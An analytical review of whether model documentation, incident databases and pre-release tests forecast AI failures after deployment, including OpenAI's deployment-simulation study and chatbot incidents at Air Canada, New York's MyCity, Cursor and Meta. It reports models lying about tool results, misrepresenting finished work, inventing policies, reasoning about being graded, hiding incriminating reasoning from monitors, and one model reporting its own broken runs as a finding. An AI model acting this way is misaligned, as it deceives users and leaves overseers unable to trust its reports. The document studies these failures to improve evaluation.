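Incident databases are also a doubtful standard for judging the cards because of how they collect records. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known ones. Volunteers send material, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what qualifies. Just 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which holds the PocketOS record, is automated. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models decide whether the event is an incident. The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so it may count a follow-up story a month later as a new incident. In the first half of 2026 it listed 9,218 incidents, while the AI Incident Database listed 1,460.

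Both databases miss a great deal. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and pass it to somebody who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of all cases got through each filter, only one in 64 would reach the database. (Nobody knows the real proportions.)

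Incident records are especially likely to miss business losses that companies keep quiet. If a support bot misquotes a refund policy and the retailer pays the refund, the retailer has no reason to tell anyone. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing what their agents did. Invented citations in legal filings are an exception, because they leave a court record and a separate database collects those cases. Overreliance may therefore account for only 2% of recorded incidents because it rarely does damage, or because the damage seldom makes the news.

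*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention to AI increases the number of reports, but individual failures may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The Stanford AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). Such counts can rise because people report more incidents, because they use AI more, or because each use has become more dangerous.

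Recorded incidents can increase even as the rate of harm falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots respond badly when people in the US seek support with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Matching records in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimate that bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the number of these conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and the researchers' model gave only a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. But a deployer who looked only at the incident records would probably have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

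### Matching incidents to a company's own warnings

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a case-by-case test, but it uses financial filings instead of model documentation. It compares incidents from three public databases with what the companies involved had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies listed in the US must describe their material risks in these filings and can be liable for misstatements. The study matched 1,901 incidents to both a filing in force beforehand and one from afterwards.

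In 45% of cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk, out of a list of 24, before the incident. In 50%, it disclosed the type neither before nor after. The share disclosed in advance was higher for system failures, at 62%. These include false information, unreliable performance and security holes. The paper's headline figure of 67% for system failures also counts risks that companies disclosed only after the incident.

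Even the 62% overstates how well the filings predicted particular failures. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year, 54% of system failures still counted as disclosed in advance. So a good part of the 62% comes from companies listing many types of risk. Some of the 54% is probably real foresight, though, because shuffling changes little at a company like Tesla, whose incidents are mostly similar.

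Many of the matching passages are also vague. The researchers checked 94 of the incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed both before and after they happened. One of their two coders judged that the earlier filing described the harm for the same kind of system in 46 cases, described it only in general terms in 43, and didn't describe it in the other five. For example, Microsoft's line that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a general match for hallucinations by its Bing chatbot. Tesla, whose filings describe crashes with its driver-assistance system switched on, supplied 26 of the 46 specific matches. If this sample is typical, a specific warning preceded only about 22% of the 1,901 incidents.

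The results also depend heavily on how broad the categories are. With the seven categories that Rao and colleagues used, the share of incidents without a matching disclosure falls from 50% to 42%. If any mention of harm from AI counts as a match, it falls to 26%. The same would probably happen with model cards, so broad categories will tend to make the documentation look better than it is.

Companies had disclosed the risk type in earlier SEC filings for 58% of incidents in which they supplied the AI system, but only 24% of those in which they deployed someone else's. This fits the concern that deployers know less than suppliers do about the risks of the systems they use, although deployers may also have left out risks too small to interest investors. SEC filings are weak evidence about model documentation because companies write them for shareholders and because the sample excludes OpenAI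 and Anthropic, which had no such filings.

Another 2026 study, *The Agent Incident Registry* by Kumar, HN and colleagues, compares incidents with tests rather than documents. It collected 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrated vulnerabilities. In 92 of these, nobody was attacking the agent, and 87 of the 92 involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a published security test, involve an attacker, so an agent could get a perfect score and still delete a customer's data when nobody is attacking it. They work for a company that sells security products for agents, but the comparison doesn't depend much on their judgement, since the test's design is public.

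### What a case-by-case test would need

A better study would start with a list of incidents chosen before anyone reads the documents, and identify the exact model and product in each. Public records often lack this information. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reports that developers need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, but most flaw-reporting systems collect only the model's name. Kumar and colleagues couldn't establish the agent's level of tool access in any of their 487 records, although a useful warning about deletion would include tool access among its conditions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports include the exact model and system version and a link to any published system card.

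There is no agreement yet on what AI incident reports should contain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several proposed templates. The European Commission's template focuses on identifying the product and its version, while one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also asks for model cards and system cards. The paper also finds no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. Such records would help this kind of study, because a data deletion that was reversed from a backup tests a warning just as well as one that ruined a company.

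The researchers would then need the documents as they stood on the day the harm began. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the dates in the databases fell a median of 117 days after the harm began. If they had used those dates throughout, they would have counted 106 more cases as disclosed in advance, because of filings that companies made after the harm had started.

Next, readers who don't know which failures occurred would score each document on the four tests, to avoid hindsight bias. Software can help with the search. For example, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) ranks past incidents by their relevance to a new product. But the software doesn't determine whether a passage was specific enough to act on.

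The study would also need cases in which the failure did not happen. For each incident, the researchers could find a similar deployer that used a different model without trouble, and check whether that model's card contained the same warning. They could then calculate how much a warning should change a reader's expectations:

$$\frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{no failure})}$$

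Suppose the cards contained a warning in 60% of cases with a failure and 20% of cases without one. The warning would be three times as common in cases with a failure, a ratio of 3. A deployer who had estimated a 5% chance of the failure (odds of 1 to 19) should raise that estimate to about 14% (3 to 19) after finding the warning. A ratio of 1 would mean the warning carries no information. Fifty incidents would give only a rough estimate, because an observed 60% would be compatible with a true figure from about 46% to 72%.

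Testing a published failure rate requires a count of uses as well as failures. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For a coding editor, the question might be in how many sessions per year the agent deleted something the user wanted to keep, out of all sessions in which it could write to production data. Incident databases can supply a minimum number of deletions. The vendor or developer would have to supply the number of sessions from its logs, so outside researchers can't calculate the rate on their own.

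## Do published test scores forecast behaviour after release?

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used the company's usage logs, which outside researchers lack, to check whether the kind of test result it publishes in its system cards had predicted how often its models misbehaved with real users. For the failures they could compare, the test results predicted this poorly. Deployment simulation, the alternative they propose, was better at spotting large changes, but overall it predicted no better than assuming that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

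### How deployment simulation works

Suppose that OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. A simulation has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of messages that users sent to GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to that message and cut everything after it.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply in each conversation.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
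4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the graders. Each grader is a model with fixed written instructions for recognising one kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders go through real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Freezing the graders stops anyone from changing the definition of misbehaviour after seeing the results, but it doesn't correct the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are half the true rate.

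The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, from August 2025 to March 2026, with four reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the data, so the study made forecasts only for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each forecast covers 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI's rules disallow or that could harm a vulnerable user, such as hate or encouragement of delusions. The other nine include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

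Williams and colleagues compared simulation with two other ways of forecasting. The first uses the challenging prompts that OpenAI reports on in its system cards, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. If a new model fails more of them than its predecessor did, that counts as a prediction that the real rate of misbehaviour will rise. The second is to assume that each rate will stay the same.

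### Did the rate go up or down?

In the nine categories of disallowed content that have challenging prompts, there were 13 cases where a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%). The challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is about what guessing would achieve. Across all 20 categories, simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

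Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the whole difference between 12 and 7 comes from two categories. Three of the five cases that make up the difference concern extremism. None of the four models failed any challenging prompt about extremism, so their scores always tied, and the researchers counted ties as misses. Without those three cases, the gap narrows to 9 out of 10 for simulation and 7 out of 10 for the challenging prompts. The other two cases concern help with violent crime. In one of them, failures on the challenging prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the real rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies.

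The ties still matter because a perfect score on a system card looks reassuring. The extremism score stayed perfect while the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. GPT-5.4 also failed none of the challenging prompts about non-violent crime. The researchers used the record of earlier models to convert that score into a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and simulation had forecast 12.0.

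The scores on the challenging prompts also tended to move together across categories. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on these prompts rose in all eight categories that had any, but the real rate rose in only four. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures fell in all eight, but the real rate fell in only five. Simulation was wrong in a similar way for this second change, predicting a fall in every category. The prompts may be better at detecting that a model has become stricter or looser in general than at detecting a change in one kind of failure.

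In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says its comparisons with earlier models on challenging prompts are meant to show relative performance. Scores did badly in this study when used that way, to judge whether a new model is better or worse than earlier ones. They may still be accurate about hard cases, since a model can improve on prompts that earlier models failed while getting worse at requests that ordinary users make far more often.

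### How close were the predicted rates?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Across the 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean the points fell on a perfect straight line.

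That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others and these differences tend to persist from one model to the next. Any forecast that gets the rough order right will therefore correlate strongly with the outcome. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, while reusing GPT-5.2's actual rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. Both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

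Six of the 20 categories show how uneven the forecasts were. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
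| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. Simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. This category is the closest to hallucination, but it is narrower because the grader counts only statements that the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue. An invented court case wouldn't count if nothing in the model's reasoning indicated that it was false.

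Before GPT-5.4 came out, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast $p$ against the number of flagged replies $K$ in a sample of $N$:

$$-\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true, so lower is better. Simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. Common behaviours affect the average most, and simulation's success in forecasting lies about tools and its failure in forecasting fabricated facts almost cancelled out.

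Simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it hadn't. OpenAI argues that large changes are the most important to predict, which is reasonable for a company deciding whether to launch a model. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Selecting those categories afterwards also puts the assumption of no change at a disadvantage, because it is certain to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them.

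Before launch, a developer would want to know how often a predicted large change comes true. Simulation predicted that the rates of eight behaviours would differ from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of them moved in the predicted direction. This is a harder test than the one behind the 92%, which compared one simulation with another, so errors common to both tended to cancel.

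The history of the forecasts is another reason for caution. The researchers filed a set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, in which the simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts was small enough to be chance. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. These were still blind, because nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes. The researchers later found two errors in their analysis, and correcting them made simulation look worse. In the final version, simulation beats the challenging prompts on rates in 6 of 9 categories, but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation. To their credit, they published all three versions.

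### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 in conversations it had already had with users. The model and conversations matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies in the older GPT-5.2 conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what users ask. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently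 from the live product, and they have since fixed it.

That is more encouraging for OpenAI, which can make its tests match its own product more closely, than for deployers. If a small mismatch between OpenAI's test setup and ChatGPT can produce a 21-fold error, a rate measured in ChatGPT may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with a retailer's instructions and tools.

Real rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. OpenAI's updates to the system prompt probably caused some of this variation. Whatever the cause, an accurate published rate could be out of date within weeks.

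Calculator hacking was also the only case in which the study could test whether the audit can discover a new failure. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and auditing a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have caught it before release. But the behaviour was fairly common, so this is weak evidence about whether the audit would catch rarer failures.

### The businesses that the study leaves out

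Williams and colleagues left out API traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), temporary chats and OpenAI's own employees. They also left out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and every conversation with a file attached.

Most deployers are in one of the excluded groups. A retailer's support bot would normally run through the API. A law firm would probably use an enterprise plan or a vendor's tool, and its lawyers would upload documents. The forecasts describe consumer use of ChatGPT, where people may ask for different things and no business's instructions shape the replies.

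The comparison with system card tests is narrower still, because challenging prompts exist only for the nine categories of disallowed content, such as hate, extremism and sexual content. The 54% figure therefore doesn't show whether the cards' scores for hallucination or prompt injection forecast behaviour after release, and the study doesn't cover Anthropic's cards. The result was probably poor because hard cases are a biased sample of what users ask, and that problem applies to any company's tests of this kind.

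### Replaying an agent

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would make the replay realistic, but the model could then do the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

The researchers had another model simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator four aids: a record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four,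 which is about what guessing would produce.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 in this environment, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. They forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they don't report how GPT-5.5 actually behaved. There is therefore good evidence that the simulated tools are realistic, but not yet any evidence that the method forecasts a new agent's behaviour. OpenAI's staff are also unusual users, so a simulation of their work can't include a password that a small company left in a file, unless someone at OpenAI did the same.

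### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores will make it look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from a real user. The copies labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that the copies mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

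The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while doing the task. In alignment tests, 1.2% to 26.8% of samples contained a statement that it was being evaluated, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored, appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. The monitoring models also classified such thoughts as affecting GPT-5.2's behaviour more often in the tests than in the simulations. These results don't measure how much test scores are distorted, so a reader can't use them to correct a published score.

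Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain why the challenging prompts forecast badly, because real users wrote those prompts. It is a bigger problem for the alignment chapters of system cards, where many tests use invented scenarios. In the Astra card, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment results.

Simulation avoids most of the clues, but its graders detect deception by reading the model's reasoning, which works only while that reasoning shows what the model intends. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. If this continues, simulations of later models could miss deception that they would have caught in GPT-5.4.

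### Can outsiders check?

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study with ChatGPT's private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with real-world misalignment rates.

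The old conversations predicted real rates better than one might expect, with a correlation of 0.65 and 95% of estimates within a factor of about 11. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as it would be hidden from most outsiders, raised the average error on misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. In the main study, Williams and colleagues found that estimates from WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time.

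WildChat did much worse on the six categories most closely tied to agents, which include fabricated facts and lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, so the two figures must come from different calculations, and the size of the gap is uncertain. Some gap is to be expected, because about two thirds of WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% are a single greeting.

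Sheahan and Carroll also found some evidence in favour of traditional tests. They replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that looks for serious misbehaviour in invented conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Tests that use invented conversations can therefore give much the same ranking of models' overall behaviour as ordinary chats do. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality rather than the rare, dangerous behaviour that Petri is meant to find. The judge may also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it changed little, but the replacement was also an OpenAI model.

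### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Simulation can't measure some of the rare failures that worry deployers. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The method that Jones and colleagues developed can go further, because it doesn't need to observe the failure at full scale. They estimate the probability $p$ that each test query produces the bad behaviour, even if that probability is tiny, and convert it into a score:

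$$s = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

For the riskiest queries, this score tends to rise by a constant amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 100. The line predicts that the riskiest in 10,000 will fail about 5% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%. A developer could therefore anticipate a serious failure even if every reply in the test was fine.

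The forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This difference matters because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. But each forecast relies on a line fitted to only ten data points, so another sample of queries could give a different result.

The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. In the misuse experiments, a model wrote all of the queries and the researchers split them into a "test" set and a "deployment" set, so the assumption held by design. In most of those experiments, they could also calculate $p$ directly, as the probability that the model would produce a particular sentence about a dangerous chemical. An agent can destroy data in many ways, so a developer would have to run each task many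 times to estimate $p$. Combining the two approaches seems promising. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling.

### Benchmarks and real work

Forecasting from capability benchmarks is also difficult. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

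One failure was the kind a deployer might not notice. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including these two, met the employee standard in the November round. The six included the two top models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so a business couldn't infer from a leading score on the index that a model was ready to take over this work.

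Benchmarks differ from real work partly because they focus on separating new models from old ones. Hong and colleagues point out that they also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for them. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation whose staff set the standard, so the results may not apply to a law firm or a call centre. The tasks also measure the quality of a model's work, not how often it does something harmful. But a trial of this kind can lead directly to a decision. Epoch found that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so it dropped that task from the set and now partly automates it.

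## Which customer service failures were foreseeable from the documents?

Any company that deploys a customer service chatbot can expect some wrong answers, but it can rarely learn from the model's documentation how often they will occur or which questions will cause them. In the best-known cases, nobody can compare the failure with a system card because the public record doesn't identify the model.

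### Real rules that chatbots got wrong

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the actual rule, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund. In the small claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

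The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the tribunal's decision leaves it unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot used AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If an employee had written the reply in advance, no model documentation applied to it. Even so, people often cite the case as an AI hallucination. In Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025), for example, a security executive lists it among the headlines about hallucinating chatbots.

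The four tests therefore can't be applied to a model card here. But the airline had both the chatbot and the correct page, so it could have found the error by comparing them. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day to ask about the size of the discount, but the tribunal saw no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about timing.

New York City's MyCity chatbot also got real rules wrong. The city launched it as a pilot in October 2023 to help business owners deal with government. The Mayor's Office announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), also promised a framework for evaluating AI tools and protecting against their risks. In 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested the bot. According to VICE, they found that it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers (a federal rent subsidy) and told business owners they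 could legally take their workers' tips.

THE CITY (2024) reported that, before the investigation, the bot's page included a note that the bot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". Read generously, the note identified the type of failure, but it gave no error rate and no conditions under which errors were more likely. For example, it included no warning that questions about housing law were riskier than questions about opening hours. The city deployed the bot and published the note for users, so it already knew that the bot could be wrong.

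Afterwards the city described the bot as a beta product and told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal advice. This warning did better on the test of reach because it gave users something to do. But a business owner who follows it still has to look up the rules, which is the work the bot was supposed to save them.

Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, also knew of the Air Canada case. He brought it up on a panel and said "That can't happen to government", according to The Markup (2024). The city kept the bot online even after the journalists published their findings, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*.

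The bot's problems lasted into 2026. An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) found that it "appears to be unable to provide accurate or consistent information". In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to shut it down to save money and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup (2026) reported that the city had not set a date for taking it offline by the end of that month. The bot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI platform, but such a platform can offer many models, so a reader can't tell from its name which system card to check.

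### A rule that never existed

In April 2025, the code editor Cursor was logging some users out when they switched between computers. Those who wrote to customer support got an email from a bot called "Sam", which explained that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. In one version of the reply, quoted by freeCodeCamp, the bot wrote that Cursor works with "one device per subscription, as a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy. A software fault that created unwanted sessions on slow connections probably caused the logouts, according to a report from The Register reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. By the time the company explained this, users were reporting that they had cancelled their subscriptions.

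Anysphere, which makes Cursor, is a vendor of the editor but was the deployer of this support bot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists the bot's developer as "Unknown LLM developer", so again there is no card to compare. Anysphere would have known without a card that models make things up, since its whole business depends on them. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, argued that Cursor could have avoided the mess if its leaders had understood that AI makes mistakes and can't take responsibility for them. That seems too strong, because Anysphere's leaders could have accepted this general warning and still not known that a question about an unexplained fault was especially risky.

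Such a question is risky because the right answer may not exist yet. Anysphere was still investigating the logouts when it apologised, so its help pages are unlikely to have explained them. The bot made up a plausible reason and gave it to several customers, when it could have said it didn't know or passed the email to a person. Checking a bot's answers against the company's written policies would have caught Air Canada's error, but it might not have shown that Anysphere's bot made up answers, because such a check only includes questions that the policies answer.

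The missing handover to a human made things worse. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said the company used AI-assisted replies as the "first filter" for support emails, but at least some customers with unusual problems never got past it. Another customer, Melanie Warrick, told Goldman that support had sent her the same canned and probably AI-generated response several times without fixing her problem, and that she stopped using the product. Cursor responded to the login affair by labelling AI replies, which gives customers a reason to doubt them but doesn't make the bot less likely to invent answers.

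### Unauthorised discounts and hijacked accounts

A bot can also offer terms the company never agreed to. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa describes a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small UK business's chatbot to create a discount and then keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the bot generated a coupon code. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled it. The account comes from a single social media post, so it is weak evidence that this happened as described and no evidence of how often it happens. But it does illustrate how persistence raises the risk. If a bot refuses a discount 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer who asks 30 times has about a 26% chance of getting one.

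There is better evidence for a much larger case in 2026, because Meta had to report it to state governments. From April 17, attackers used an AI-assisted tool for recovering Instagram accounts to reset other people's passwords. Meta discovered this on May 31. The Maine Attorney General lists 20,225 people affected. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not check whether the email address supplied belonged to the account, so it sent reset links to strangers. Accounts with two-factor authentication were protected. Meta calls its count of 37 people in Nebraska an upper bound, because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. The total of 20,225 is probably an upper bound for the same reason.

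According to Meta, the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and the bug was in separate code. Meta has a reason to say this, because customers may find a coding error less alarming than an AI that strangers can fool. But the repair it promised, a proper check of the email address before any reset, fits the explanation. If Meta is right, the attackers didn't have to manipulate the model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection in its system card would have been just as dangerous in this product.

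Meta's letter doesn't name the model or make clear whether the recovery tool was part of the support assistant that Meta (2026) had launched on Facebook and Instagram in March. The launch post describes that assistant as reliable, lists password resets among its functions, and states that Meta had begun offering it to some people who couldn't log in. It also states that the assistant typically responds in under five seconds and that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience. The post fails all four tests. It contains no error rate for the assistant and no conditions under which it might fail, although it does include figures for Meta's content moderation systems, such as a drop of more than 60% in one kind of mistake.

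Meta built and ran the tool, so there was no separate vendor to withhold a warning from the deployer. The company apparently hadn't noticed the bug, so it couldn't have documented it.

### Which checks fit which causes

The causes call for different precautions, and better answers from the model would help with only some of them:

| Cause | Case | Check that might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
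| Real rule misstated | Air Canada, MyCity | Compare the bot's answers with the official text |
| Invented rule | Cursor | Ask questions that the official text doesn't answer |
| Unauthorised concession | UK shop | Set a maximum discount in the ordering software |
| Manipulated support system | Meta | Verify the account's email address before any reset |
| No handover to a person | Cursor | Route unexplained faults to staff |

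A system card could plausibly help deployers foresee the failures in the first two rows by reporting how often a model departs from the documents it is given. The other failures depend mainly on software and staffing that the model's developer never sees.

### How tau-bench works

The published tests closest to this kind of work are tau-bench and its successors. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wanted to know whether a model could deal with a customer while following a company's rules, which earlier benchmarks didn't test. The original has 115 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a reservation. Each task has four steps:

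1. One model plays the customer, following a written instruction that describes what the customer wants.
2. The model under test plays the support agent. It gets the company's policy and tools for looking up and changing records.
3. The two have a conversation, during which the agent may change the database.
4. A program checks the result. The database must match the one correct final state, and the agent's replies must contain any information that the task requires.

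The agent would fail if it issued a refund that the policy forbids, because the database would end up in the wrong state. It would also fail if it refused a refund that the policy allows. The final score doesn't separate these two errors, although the first costs the company money and the second angers a customer.

Tau-bench checks what the agent tells the customer less thoroughly than it checks the database. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the program looks for particular strings of text in the replies. An agent could therefore include the required information, add a rule that doesn't exist, and still pass if the database came out right. Moffatt's chatbot gave misleading information without changing any booking incorrectly, and Cursor's bot didn't need to change a record to mislead people.

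A successor, tau2-bench, adds technical support for mobile phones. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer also has tools in these tasks, so the agent has to guide the customer through some steps. This is closer to Cursor's situation, where the problem involved the customer's own computers and connection.

### What a 90% success rate means

Yao and colleagues also proposed a measure of consistency called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If $p_t$ is the chance of success in one attempt at task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then for independent attempts

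$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^k$$

With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary success rate. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success at every task. The chance that it handles eight customers with the same request correctly is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

So in 57% of such groups of eight, at least one customer gets the wrong result.

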